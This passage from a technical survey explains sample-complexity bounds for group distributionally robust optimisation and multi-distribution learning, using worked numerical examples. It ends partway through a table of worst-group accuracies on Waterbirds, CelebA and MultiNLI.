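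A single sample per round is also enough if the learner draws the group according to the current weights q. The model step then needs no correction, since a group with weight 0.7 is drawn with probability 0.7. Updating the weights is harder because the learner sees only the loss of the group it drew. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler picks one slot machine per round and never learns what the others would have paid.

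The standard bandit method divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw. For example, a group with weight 0.1 and loss 0.9 has an estimated loss of 9 about once in ten rounds and 0 otherwise, which averages out at 0.9. The regret bound multiplies the squared estimate by the group's weight, so a large estimate counts for less when the weight is small. Since group g is drawn with probability q_g, which is also its weight, it contributes q_g × q_g × (ℓ/q_g)² = ℓ² on average, whatever its weight. The m groups together contribute at most mM², compared with m²M² in the proof for uniform sampling.

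Soma and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm they call GDRO-EXP3 and arrive at a sample complexity of order

(G²D² + M² m log m) / ε².

The sample bound now adds a term for fitting the model, G²D², to a term for tracking the groups' losses, M² m log m. With one sample per group per round, the total is m(G²D² + M² log m)/ε², so the model-fitting term is multiplied by m. This difference matters for models that are hard to fit. With m = 100, GD = 10, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the explicit bounds of Zhang and colleagues give about 42 million samples for one per group per round and 1.6 million for their own bandit algorithm.

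It isn't clear that uniform sampling needs a factor of m² in the number of samples. Weighing its squared estimates in the same way also gives at most mM² on average, so part of the m² may come from the proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) clipped such estimates when they got too large and obtained order m log m / ε², though only for the average over runs. But uniform sampling does waste data. If nearly all the weight is on one group out of a hundred, about 99 samples in 100 hardly change the model.

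In experiments with linear models, Soma and colleagues found that GDRO-EXP3 and a variant converged faster than the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. They used the Adult census data with six groups and synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups. On the synthetic data, the advantage widened as the number of groups grew. Soma and colleagues replaced the basic bandit method with a more stable version and tuned the step sizes for every algorithm.

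### The bounds in numbers

The explicit formulas show how much is at stake. Sagawa and colleagues bound the expected excess after T rounds by

2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T),

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ limit the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Setting all three to 1, with m = 4 and ε = 0.1, gives T = 40 × 16 × (1 + log 4) / 0.01, or about 153,000. The table compares this with the two algorithms of Zhang and colleagues, again with every constant at 1.

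| How the learner samples | Samples per round | Samples for m = 4 | Samples for m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, uniformly at random | 1 | 153,000 | 224 million |
| Every group | m | 38,200 | 2.2 million |
| One group, according to the weights | 1 | 37,900 | 0.73 million |

These figures bound the average over runs. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the formula for sampling every group rises from about 38,000 samples to 2.3 million when m = 4. All three algorithms set their step sizes from T, so the user must choose the number of rounds in advance. Zhang and colleagues give versions of their own algorithms with shrinking step sizes that can be stopped at any time, but these have an extra factor of log T in the error.

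For Waterbirds, 153,000 rounds amount to about 32 times the training set. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 photographs, and uniform sampling would need about 38,000 fresh ones. Even the algorithm that samples every group would need about 9,500 to reach an excess loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In practice people go through the same photographs many times. The theorem still holds if each round redraws a photograph at random from the 56, because this is the same as sampling from a population of just those 56 photographs. But the theorem then bounds the worst-group loss on the training data, and extra rounds don't bring that loss closer to the expected loss.

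### A gap in the earlier proofs

Zhang and colleagues argue that two earlier proofs of the better rate are incomplete. Soma and colleagues compare θ̄ with weights q that stay fixed from run to run, but the worst group depends on θ̄, which depends on the samples drawn in that run. Suppose that in half of all runs group 1 ends with a loss of 0.4 and group 2 with 0.2, and in the other half the losses are swapped. Averaged over runs, each group has a loss of 0.3, but the worst-group loss is 0.4 every time. A bound that holds on average for each fixed group therefore doesn't bound the average worst-group loss.

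The other proof concerns a method that Haghtalab and coauthors published in 2022. The method draws one sample per group and reuses these samples to update the weights for m rounds. From the third of these rounds on, the model depends on the samples, so its average loss on them is no longer an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. Haghtalab and coauthors later switched to a bandit method.

Zhang and colleagues repair the argument with a bandit algorithm called Exp3-IX, which divides 1 − ℓ by q_g + γ for a small positive γ. If a weight falls to 0.001, dividing by the weight alone can produce an estimate of 1,000, but with γ = 0.01 the estimate is at most 91. This makes the estimates slightly biased but much less variable, which lets the proof cover comparisons chosen after the run. The total number of samples remains of order m log m / ε².

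Soma and colleagues also have an algorithm, GDRO-TINF, whose bound has no factor log m and is, they say, optimal up to a constant. The same objection applies to its proof. Zhang and colleagues point to a conjecture from bandit theory that the logarithm is unavoidable when the losses depend on the player's earlier choices, as they do here, so a repaired bound may have to include it.

### A lower bound from tossing coins

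The lower bound of Soma and colleagues does not have this problem. They consider models described by one number θ between 0 and 1. In every group, the loss is the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1, plus a term that depends on the model. This term is a(1 − θ) for groups 1 to m − 1 and aθ for group m, where a is a small positive number.

If all the coins are fair, the best model is θ = 1/2, with a worst-group loss of 1/2 + a/2. If instead one of the first m − 1 coins comes up 1 with probability 1/2 + a, its group becomes the hardest, and the best model is θ = 1, with a worst-group loss of 1/2 + a. Every θ has an excess of at least a/4 in at least one of these cases, the fair case if θ ≥ 3/4 and the biased case if θ < 3/4.

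The learner therefore has to find out whether one of m − 1 coins is biased, without knowing which one. Telling a fair coin from one with bias a takes on the order of 1/a² tosses, and tossing one coin gives no information about the others. For an excess of 0.01, a is 0.04 and 1/a² is 625. With 101 groups there are 100 coins, so the learner needs about 62,500 samples, up to a constant, even though the model has only one parameter.

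Theorem 5 of Soma and colleagues puts this together with a known lower bound for learning from a single distribution. For any algorithm that takes T samples, there is a convex problem on which the expected excess is at least a constant times the larger of GD/√T and M√(m/T). In terms of samples, this is order

(G²D² + M² m) / ε².

Soma and colleagues prove the theorem without a factor of log m, although later papers do not always quote it that way. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) gives it without the logarithm in its introduction and with it in its review of related work. Since the proved lower bound has no logarithm, a factor of log m separates it from the best upper bound that still holds given the objection of Zhang and colleagues. For yes/no classifiers, where the VC dimension d replaces G²D², the number of samples needed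 is also the sum of a term for the model and a term for the groups.

### When only a few groups are hard

The coin example is difficult because all the suspect groups have nearly the same loss. Often some groups are clearly easier than others, and a learner could soon stop sampling them. Nguyen and colleagues formalise this as a condition called (λ, β)-sparsity. It requires that for every model θ there is a set of at most β groups, each with a loss at least λ higher than that of every group outside the set. The set may change with θ. If a model has losses of 0.50, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15 on four groups, the first two form such a set for λ = 0.25.

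Their algorithm begins by collecting enough samples from every group to estimate all the losses of all the models to within a fraction of λ. In each round it uses these estimates to list the hard groups at the current model, and then samples only from the list. The weights follow a "sleeping bandit" method, designed for slot machines that are out of order in some rounds. For a model with P parameters, the total is of order

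m P log(GDm/δ) / λ² + (G²D² + β) log(m/δ) / ε².

The number of groups now affects the 1/ε² term only through a logarithm. If we ignore logarithms and constants and set m = 100, β = 2, P = 5, GD = 1 and ε = 0.01, then with λ = 0.2 finding the hard groups takes 12,500 samples and the rest takes 30,000, compared with about a million in the worst case. With λ = 0.02, the search alone takes 1.25 million samples, so the condition gives no reduction from the worst case. A matching lower bound shows that some sparse problems need on the order of (G²D² + β)/ε² samples.

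However, the constants are large. With ten groups, five parameters, λ = 0.2, GD = 1 and δ = 0.01, the paper's formula for the initial collection gives about 65 million samples per group. The user also has to know λ. Nguyen and colleagues give a version that finds a good λ with an extra factor of log(1/ε), but it is too slow to run when there are many parameters. A practical variant starts with λ = 1 and lowers it whenever the list of hard groups gets too long. Its guarantee applies when ε is small compared with the best λ, with β replaced by log m if log m is larger.

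Nguyen and colleagues tried the practical variant on the Adult data, with ten groups by race and gender and a linear classifier on five features. It soon found lists of fewer than three hard groups and settled on λ = 1/512 after roughly 36,000 samples. It then got within 0.00004 of the lowest possible worst-group loss using well under 400,000 samples, while the mirror-descent method of Zhang and colleagues had trouble getting that close with nearly a million. However, the short lists appeared for models near the optimum, whereas the theory requires them for every model.

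Over 60% of the samples came from the group of American Indian and Eskimo women, who make up 186 of the 48,842 people in the data. A run of a million rounds therefore draws each of the 186 records more than 3,000 times on average. The experiment treats the dataset as the whole population, so an error of 0.00004 is relative to these particular people. For 186 new samples and a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives an uncertainty of ±0.10 at 95% confidence. To meet the theorem's assumption that new samples are available on demand, a real survey would have to find hundreds of thousands more people from the group.

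### Groups with different sample budgets

In the case between a fixed dataset and unlimited sampling, each group has its own sample budget n_g, perhaps because some data is expensive to collect. The obvious method takes one sample from each group per round until the smallest group runs out. If that group has n_min samples, the error is of order √(log m / n_min) for every group, and most of the data in the larger groups goes unused.

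Zhang and colleagues have two methods that use more of the available data. Both replace the worst-group loss with the largest value of p_g L_g(θ), where p_g is a factor that grows with the group's budget. The simpler method, non-uniform sampling, includes group g in a round with probability p_g = n_g/n_max, where n_max is the largest budget. The error on group g is then of order √(n_max log m) / n_g. The other method draws a batch from every group in each round, with larger batches for groups with more data, so that the estimates of their losses are less noisy. If the losses are also smooth, the error on group g is of order (1/n_min + 1/√n_g) log m.

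In the earlier example of 10,000 bird photographs, 9,500 are against the usual background and 500 against the wrong one. If we ignore logarithms and constants, stopping at the smallest budget gives an error of 0.045 for both groups. Non-uniform sampling gives 0.010 for the large group but 0.195 for the small one. Batches give 0.012 and 0.047, so compared with stopping at the smallest budget, they greatly reduce the large group's error and only slightly increase the small group's.

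But these errors are relative to a different target, the best achievable value v of the largest p_g L_g(θ). The guarantee for group g is then a loss of at most v/p_g plus the error. Under non-uniform sampling the small group has p_g = 500/9,500, so its target is 19v, which may well be above 1. Model A from the opening example, with error rates of 2% and 60%, scores 0.032 on the weighted objective, while model B, with 8% and 10%, scores 0.08. Non-uniform sampling therefore favours model A, which group DRO should reject.

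Zhang and colleagues remark that v is small if one model does well on every group, and then the change of target hardly matters. Otherwise, someone who wants to protect the rare group should use batches. With batches, the paper's factors are 3.8 for the large group and 1 for the small one, which gives 0.60 for model A and 0.30 for model B. This target still differs from the plain worst-group loss, because it requires a loss nearly four times lower on the large group than on the small one.

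### Computation on a fixed dataset

A separate question is how much computation it takes to minimise the worst-group training loss on a fixed dataset. Carmon and Hausler count how often an algorithm must evaluate the loss or gradient on a single example. Here ε is the gap to the lowest possible worst-group training loss, and N is the number of training examples.

For convex losses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, going through all the data at each step costs N/ε² evaluations. The game-based methods cost m/ε², because each round uses only a few examples. The algorithm of Carmon and Hausler costs

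N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε².

The method replaces the maximum over groups with a smooth approximation that is off by at most ε/2, then solves a sequence of small problems, each minimising the objective inside a tiny ball around the current point. The group losses barely change within the ball, so the group weights computed at its centre remain nearly right, and random steps that take little computation, with small corrections, are enough to solve each problem. About 1/ε^(2/3) balls suffice, and each needs roughly one pass through the data in addition to the random steps.

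For a convex model on a dataset the size of Waterbirds, with four groups and ε = 0.01, the formulas give about 40,000 evaluations for the game and 113,000 for the ball method. With ε = 0.001, the game needs about 4 million and the ball method about 1.5 million, which a refinement reduces to about 1.1 million if the losses are also mildly smooth. The ball method, which allows groups to overlap, also becomes the better choice as the number of groups m grows, because its evaluation count depends on m only through logarithms. At ε = 0.01, it needs fewer evaluations than the game once there are about a dozen groups.

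## Theory for classifiers: how much adaptive sampling saves

The saving from on-demand sampling for convex losses carries over to yes/no classifiers, with the VC dimension d replacing the model term. Learning theorists call this case multi-distribution learning, where each group is one distribution and the learner looks for a single predictor with a near-optimal worst-group loss.

A learner with on-demand sampling needs about (d + m)/ε² samples, while a learner that draws equally many samples from every group in advance needs about dm/ε². For d = 100, m = 50 and ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 60,000 samples instead of 2,000,000. The drawbacks of on-demand sampling are that the resulting predictor picks at random among many models and that the learner has to collect data in several rounds.

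### Why the product becomes a sum

Fitting a model to one distribution takes about d/ε² samples, here 40,000, because the learner's loss estimates have to be accurate for every model in the class at once. Checking one finished model on one group takes only about 1/ε² samples, here 400, regardless of d.

A learner that plans all its sampling in advance can't take advantage of this difference. It doesn't know which of the fifty groups, if any, is much harder than the rest, so it has to draw 40,000 samples from each. A learner that samples as it goes can fit a model to a mixture of all the groups with 40,000 samples, check it on every group with another 20,000, and then sample more from the groups where the model did badly. But it then has to fit again, and if each new fit took 40,000 new samples, fifty fits would eliminate the saving.

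Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao solved this problem in 2017 for the case where some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on any group. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) summarises their method. The learner fits a classifier to an equal mixture of the groups. If its average error is at most ε/2, then at most half of the groups can have an error above ε. The learner checks every remaining group, sets aside those that pass, and fits a new classifier to the rest. Each round at least halves the number of remaining groups, so six fits are enough for fifty groups. Because a perfect classifier exists, each fit takes only about d/ε samples and each check about 1/ε per group. The total is about (d + m)/ε up to logarithms, or 3,000 in the example, compared with 100,000 when the learner decides in advance to sample every group equally.

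This procedure gives each group its own classifier. A majority vote can combine the classifiers into one predictor, but the vote may be wrong wherever half of them are wrong, so its error can be twice their average error. Doubling does little harm if the average error is 0.01, but if the best achievable worst-group loss is 0.30, the vote's error could reach 0.60, which is useless.

### The open problem and its two solutions

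In 2022 Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao treated the general case as the game between a model and a set of group weights. For a finite class of |H| models, they reached the optimal order (log |H| + m)/ε². For an infinite class, they first had to reduce the class to a finite list of representative models, which took about d/ε samples from each group. Their bound for infinite classes was therefore (d + m)/ε² + dm/ε, which still contains the product dm.

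Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether anyone could remove the product dm. They also gave an algorithm that needs about d/ε⁴ + m/ε² samples. It runs for about 1/ε² rounds and draws about d/ε² new samples in each to fit a model. This avoids the product, but with fifty groups and ε = 0.05 the algorithm needs 16 million samples, eight times as many as sampling the groups equally in advance.

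The open-problem paper also explains why the usual proof would not be enough. That proof bounds each player's regret separately, whatever the other player does. But if an opponent may fix any sequence of groups beforehand, a learner with n samples in total can have an average regret of order √(dm/n), even when one classifier is best for all the groups. Reducing this to ε takes dm/ε² samples, so a better bound has to use the fact that the group weights depend on the model's losses and can't follow an arbitrary sequence.

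Two solutions appeared at about the same time. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) starts from an algorithm that takes about (d + m)/ε⁴ samples, in 1/ε² rounds of (d + m)/ε² samples each. If a model's losses on different groups all lie within a range of width B, about B²/ε² rounds are enough.

Peng narrows this range by running the original algorithm as a subroutine in each round, with the looser target √ε. This takes (d + m)/(√ε)⁴ = (d + m)/ε² samples per round, which is no more than before, and keeps every group's loss within √ε above the optimum. After a further step to handle groups with very low losses, the range is about 2√ε. The number of rounds falls to about 1/ε, and the total number of samples to (d + m)/ε³. The improved algorithm can then be used as the subroutine, and repeating this substitution lowers the exponent of 1/ε from 3 to 8/3, then to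 5/2, and so on towards 2.

Each repetition adds some overhead, so Peng's bound has an extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m/ε. Running time is a bigger obstacle, because one step goes through all subsets of the groups, and fifty groups have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reach (d + m)/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, with a much more direct method. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because a single group can require d/ε² samples and the coin-tossing argument from the convex case still gives a lower bound of m/ε². The table evaluates each bound with the example's numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

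| Method | Order of the bound | d = 100, m = 50, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling in advance | dm/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + m)/ε² + dm/ε | 160,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + m/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Peng | (d + m)/ε², times a slowly growing factor | 60,000 times that factor |
| Zhang, Zhan and colleagues | (d + m)/ε² | 60,000 |

### Reusing the samples

The algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues starts with equal weights q_g = 1/m on all groups and repeats four steps for about log m / ε² rounds:

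1. It tops up a stock of samples. The stock holds about N times the highest weight that each group has had so far, where N is of order (d + m)/ε². The learner buys more only when some group's weight has at least doubled since the stock last covered it.
2. It fits a model to the whole stock, using the current group weights.
3. It draws a small number of fresh samples from every group and measures the model's loss on each.
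4. It updates the group weights from the measured losses by the Hedge rule, which is the same exponential update as in the convex case.

The fitting step needs only an ERM oracle, meaning any routine that returns a model whose weighted training loss is the lowest possible or very close to it. The method is therefore fast whenever ordinary training is fast and reliable. Ordinary training of neural networks is not guaranteed to find the lowest training loss, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

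With N = 60,000, the first draw is 1,200 samples from each of the fifty groups. If one group's weight rises to 0.5, its sample count grows to 30,000 and stays there even if the weight falls again. The total number of samples used for fitting is therefore N times the sum of the groups' peak weights. If every group in turn took nearly all the weight, that sum would be close to 50 and the total close to 3 million, so adaptive sampling would save nothing.

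The hardest part of the proof shows that this can't happen. When a group gains weight, the next fit puts more emphasis on it, which tends to keep its loss down and slow the growth of its weight. A weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the run lasts about log m / ε² rounds, so only on the order of log m groups ever reach 1/4. A more elaborate argument covers the smaller peaks. Up to logarithmic factors, at most about 2ʲ groups can peak near 1/2ʲ, so each level adds roughly the same amount to the sum.

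Reusing samples needs separate justification because the weights depend on models that the learner has already fitted to the same samples. The proof handles this by ensuring that the loss estimates are accurate for all models, group weights and possible stock sizes simultaneously. This replaces d with about d + m in the number of samples, which leaves the order unchanged. The checks use fresh samples to evaluate a model that the learner has already fixed, so a few samples per group are enough in each round.

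The theorem describes how the number of samples needed grows, but it is no guide to how much data to collect. It bounds the sum of the peak weights by a constant times log⁸(m/(δε)). For m = 50 and δ = ε = 0.05, the logarithmic factor alone is about 93 million, although the sum can never exceed 50. Even with a constant of 1, this bound is smaller than the obvious limit of m only when there are at least about two trillion groups. The settings in the published pseudocode also make N about 35 trillion in the example. The algorithm may well work with far less data, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, and this caveat applies to the 60,000 in the table.

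### A random choice among models

The algorithm returns all the models it has fitted and picks one at random for each prediction. Two patients with identical records could therefore get different answers. The guarantee limits each group's error averaged over this random choice. In the convex case, the learner could avoid the problem by averaging the models' parameters, but classifiers can't be combined this way because averaging a "yes" and a "no" doesn't give a yes-or-no answer.

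*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example of how much the random choice can matter. There are m inputs, the correct label is always 1, and group i contains only input i. The class has m classifiers, and classifier i is wrong only on input i. With m = 50, choosing a classifier uniformly at random gives an error of 2% on every group, but each classifier alone has an error of 100% on one group.

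A user who draws one model at random and keeps it therefore gets very little from the theorem. The best general guarantee is that, with probability at least 1/2, the model's error on every group is at most 2m times the bound for the random predictor. If that bound is 0.15 and there are m = 50 groups, the guarantee is an error of at most 15, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

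Choosing the single model more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues construct a class, a set of groups and a bounded loss for which any algorithm that returns one fixed member of the class needs at least dm/(240,000 ε²) samples on average. (The theorem assumes ε < 0.01 and a d that is not very small compared with log m.) The constant is tiny, but the bound again grows with the product dm. Minimising the worst training loss on a fixed dataset finds such a model with about d/ε² samples from every group, or about dm/ε² in total. On-demand sampling can therefore reduce the number of samples needed to find one fixed model from the class by at most constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case.

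The remaining option is a deterministic predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote. Larsen and colleagues show that finding a good one can be intractable, even if ordinary training is easy and the learner knows every group's distribution exactly. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms, either the training time or the time per prediction must grow faster than any polynomial as d, m and 1/ε grow together.

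The proof uses discrepancy minimisation, the problem of marking points + or − so that each set in a given collection has as nearly as possible equal numbers of both. Larsen and colleagues turn each set into two groups with the same inputs, one with every label + and the other with every label −. If a classifier marks three points + in a set of four, its error is 25% on one group and 75% on the other. Its error is 50% on both only if it marks exactly two points +. Flipping a coin for each prediction gives an error of 50% on every group, but a deterministic classifier can match this only if its marking balances all the sets at once. It is NP-hard even to tell whether a perfect marking exists or every marking is far from balanced.

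This construction depends on groups that disagree about the label of the same input. If the probability of each label given the input is the same in every group, Larsen and colleagues can convert a randomised predictor into a deterministic one. Their algorithm draws about 1/ε² further samples from each group, up to logarithmic factors. If an input appears often enough to show a clear majority label, the deterministic predictor always gives that label. For every other input, the algorithm picks one of the models at random once, and the predictor always gives that model's answer. Each of these random choices has little effect on the error on any group, so their effects largely cancel out.

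The total number of samples stays at order (d + m)/ε² up to logarithms, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time if ERM does. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible inputs, a mild restriction because a computer can only store finitely many. The predictor usually lies outside the original class, so the result doesn't contradict the lower bound of order dm/ε².

Whether real groups satisfy the condition depends on how people define them. Two hospitals would satisfy it if they applied the same diagnostic standard to the same scans, but not if their standards differed. Groups that combine a label with a background, as in Waterbirds, satisfy it only if each photograph determines its label. A blurred bird that could be of either kind would always be labelled a waterbird in one group and a landbird in another, as happens with the paired groups in the hardness proof.

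### Rounds of data collection

On-demand sampling also takes time. If each round requires another labelling contract or another request to fifty hospitals, a method with thousands of rounds is impractical however few samples it uses. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, work out how many rounds are needed to achieve the saving in samples.

When a perfect classifier exists, they give an algorithm with r rounds that needs about

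(m^(2/r) d + m) / ε

samples, up to logarithms. It is a form of AdaBoost, a classic method for combining weak classifiers. In each round the learner fits a classifier to a weighted mixture of the groups, tests it on every group, and increases the weights of the groups where it failed. The final predictor is a majority vote, which works here for the reason given earlier. With 10,000 groups, the factor m^(2/r) is 100 for four rounds and 10 for eight, compared with 10,000 for sampling everything in advance. About log m rounds bring the cost down to the order (d + m)/ε, again up to logarithms.

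A lower bound shows that some trade-off between rounds and samples is unavoidable. Any algorithm with r rounds needs on the order of d m^(1/r) samples, divided by r and a power of log m, on some problem. The exponents of m in the two bounds differ by a factor of two, which matters most when there are very few rounds. With two rounds, the algorithm's formula gives dm/ε, which is no saving, while the lower bound allows a sample count that grows only as √m. With three rounds, a more sophisticated kind of boosting achieves this √m growth.

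The lower bound for two rounds comes from a problem in which the learner doesn't know how hard each group is. Every input is a string of d bits, and its label is whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. Each group's inputs are combinations of a set of basic strings. Once the learner knows the labels of these basic strings, it can work out the labels of the group's other inputs, so a group with 1,000 basic strings takes about 1,000 samples to learn. The groups use unrelated basic strings, so samples from one group don't help the learner with another.

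Suppose there are 100 groups in an unknown order. One has 10,000 basic strings, ten have 1,000 each, and 89 have 100 each. Constants aside, a learner with three rounds can proceed as follows:

1. It draws 100 samples from every group, or 10,000 in all, which is enough to recognise and learn the 89 easy groups.
2. It draws 1,000 samples from each of the other eleven, or 11,000 in all, which leaves only the hardest group.
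3. It draws 10,000 samples from that group.

The total is 31,000 samples. With only two rounds, the learner has to skip a step. It can draw 1,000 samples from each of the 100 groups and then 10,000 from the hardest, which makes 110,000 in total. Or it can draw 100 from each group and then 10,000 from each of the eleven that remain, which makes 120,000. Stopping early doesn't help, because a sample much smaller than a group's number of basic strings looks like a list of unrelated strings, whether the group has 1,000 basic strings or 10,000. With a single round, the learner would need 10,000 samples from every group, a million in total.

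If no perfect classifier exists, the earlier methods take many more rounds. With the published settings for m = 50 and δ = ε = 0.05, the algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues would return to the groups for fresh samples about 55 million times. Haghtalab and colleagues modify it to draw samples in bulk. The learner gives each group a cap equal to a fixed multiple of its highest weight so far, and draws enough data to cover any weight up to the cap. It returns for more only when a group's weight passes its cap.

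If the multiple is 2, each return means that some group's highest weight has more than doubled. A weight can double only about log₂ m times as it rises from 1/m to 1, so fifty groups need fewer than 300 rounds, whatever ε is. A second version lets a single weight exceed its cap as long as the weighted estimate as a whole stays accurate enough. It takes about √m rounds, up to logarithms, but its proof uses the earlier log⁸ bound, so the simpler count is more informative for fifty groups. Both versions keep the total sample count at order (d + m)/ε², up to logarithms.

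Getting well below √m would probably take a different kind of algorithm. Haghtalab and colleagues study an abstract version of the problem, in which the learner can only fit models to mixtures that its data covers well and measure those models' losses on each group. When ε is at most of order 1/m, any such method needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of m, unless it gives up almost all of the saving in samples. They note that Peng's algorithm uses its data differently, to narrow down the class of models, so this limit may not apply to it.

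### Noisy labels and the cost of checking

Some cases fall between having a perfect classifier, which takes 3,000 samples, and having none, which takes 60,000. In one such case, a single classifier in the class is best for every group, but each observed label is wrong with probability at most η, where η is below 1/2. Learning from a single distribution then takes about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) samples, which grows as 1/ε, as it does without noise. If learning from m groups were similarly fast, it would take about (d + m)/ε samples.

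Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this hope is wrong. (PAC learning is the standard theory of learning from one distribution.) If every label is wrong with probability 1/4, any algorithm needs on the order of

d/ε + m × min(1/ε², d/ε)

samples on some problems, even if it may return a separate classifier for each group. In the running example this is 2,000 + 50 × 400 = 22,000, compared with the hoped-for 3,000.

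The extra samples are needed to check candidate classifiers. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the best classifier on 10% of a group's inputs. With 25% label noise, the best classifier has an error of 25% and the candidate has an error of 30%. A learner that had both could compare them on the same samples, and about 1/ε would be enough because the noise would cancel out wherever the two agree. But the learner doesn't have the best classifier. It can either measure the candidate's error directly, which takes on the order of 1/ε² = 400 samples to tell 30% from 25%, or first learn the best classifier for that group, which takes about d/ε samples.

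The lower bound shows that no other method needs far fewer samples than these two. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the proof uses a group with 100 equally likely inputs and a candidate classifier that always answers 0. In one version of the problem, the candidate is right on every input, and noise makes 25% of the observed labels 1. In the other version, the true label is 1 for ten randomly chosen inputs, and 30% of the observed labels are 1. The learner can tell the versions apart by counting the 1s, which takes about 400 samples, or by waiting for inputs to repeat and checking whether some have mostly 1s, which takes about 200. With fifty groups, any one of them might contain the ten unusual inputs, so the learner has to check them all. This takes about 10,000 samples, as many as learning every group separately.

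When the learner knows the noise levels, Hanashiro and colleagues match this bound, up to logarithms, with a method like that of Blum and coauthors. Its checks take about (ε + η)/ε² samples per group, so the fast rate returns as the noise disappears. With ε = 0.05 and ignoring constants, that is 24 samples for 1% noise and 120 for 25%. A stricter target, which requires each group's classifier to match that group's own unknown lowest error, adds a term of order m√d/ε to the lower bound. This term exceeds the number of samples used for checking only if d is larger than 1/ε², which is 400 in the example.

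Zhang and Zhou prove a related upper bound without assuming that one classifier is best for every group. About (d + m)(ν + ε)/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where ν is the lowest achievable worst-group loss. In the example, the bound gives 3,000 samples when ν = 0 and 9,000 when ν = 0.10. If some classifier in the class does fairly well on every group, learning therefore needs much less data than in the worst case.

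### Paying only for labels

Their main subject is active learning, where unlabelled examples are plentiful and the learner chooses which ones to have labelled. A hospital, for example, may have plenty of scans but few hours of a radiologist's time. The learner keeps a list of models that could still be the best and asks for a label only where they disagree. As it discards models, the region of disagreement shrinks, and most new examples need no label.

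The saving depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. A model is within distance r of the best one if the two disagree on at most a fraction r of the inputs. For each r, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least one model within distance r disagrees with the best one. θ is the largest ratio of this region's share of the inputs to r, usually for r above some minimum. For thresholds on a line, the region covers at most a share r on each side of the best threshold, so θ is at most 2. For some classes and distributions the ratio is as large as 1/r, and active learning then gains little.

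An earlier method for several groups, by Rittler and Chaudhuri in 2023, still had the product dm in its bounds. Zhang and Zhou replace it with a sum. If ε is at least 100ν, so that the best model is nearly perfect, the number of labels is about

θ (d + m) log(1/ε),

with θ now the largest coefficient of any group. With θ = 2 this gives about 900 labels in the example, and halving ε adds only about 200. Without active learning, halving ε would double the number of labels.

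For smaller ε the bound becomes

θ (d + m)(log(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) + mν/ε².

With ν = 0.10 and θ = 2, the first part is about 2,100 labels and the last term is 2,000, so the total is about 4,100, compared with 9,000 without active learning. The last term does not appear when there is only one distribution. It corresponds to the number of labels needed to measure an error rate near ν to within ε on each group, so checking again takes many labels. Zhang and Zhou show that no algorithm that returns a member of the class can avoid this term.

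To get these savings, the learner must be able to draw an unlabelled example from a chosen group. It can do this when the groups are hospitals or regions, but not when the label is part of the group's definition, as in Waterbirds.

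## Controlled experiments: networks that fit every group and still fail on one

The guarantees for a fixed dataset such as Waterbirds rely on a class of models simple enough for training losses to be close to expected losses. Large neural networks are too flexible for this to hold. They can fit every training example, including those in the rare groups, so ordinary training already brings the worst-group training loss to almost zero. Group DRO then has almost nothing left to improve on the training data, and the model's performance on new examples is what matters.

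### Three datasets with a known shortcut

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues studied this situation on three datasets where a spurious attribute goes with the label in most training examples.

- **Waterbirds.** The researchers cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, and swapped the backgrounds for the rest. The smallest of the four groups is the 56 waterbirds on land.
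- **CelebA.** The label is whether a celebrity has blond or dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of 162,770 photographs.
- **MultiNLI.** The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the presence of such a word is the spurious attribute. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, in which the second sentence contains one of these words but still follows from the first.

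They started with networks already trained on other data, ResNet50 for the images and the language model BERT for the sentences. They trained these further on each dataset (fine-tuning), once with ERM and once with group DRO, using their online algorithm on small batches of examples.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
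|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
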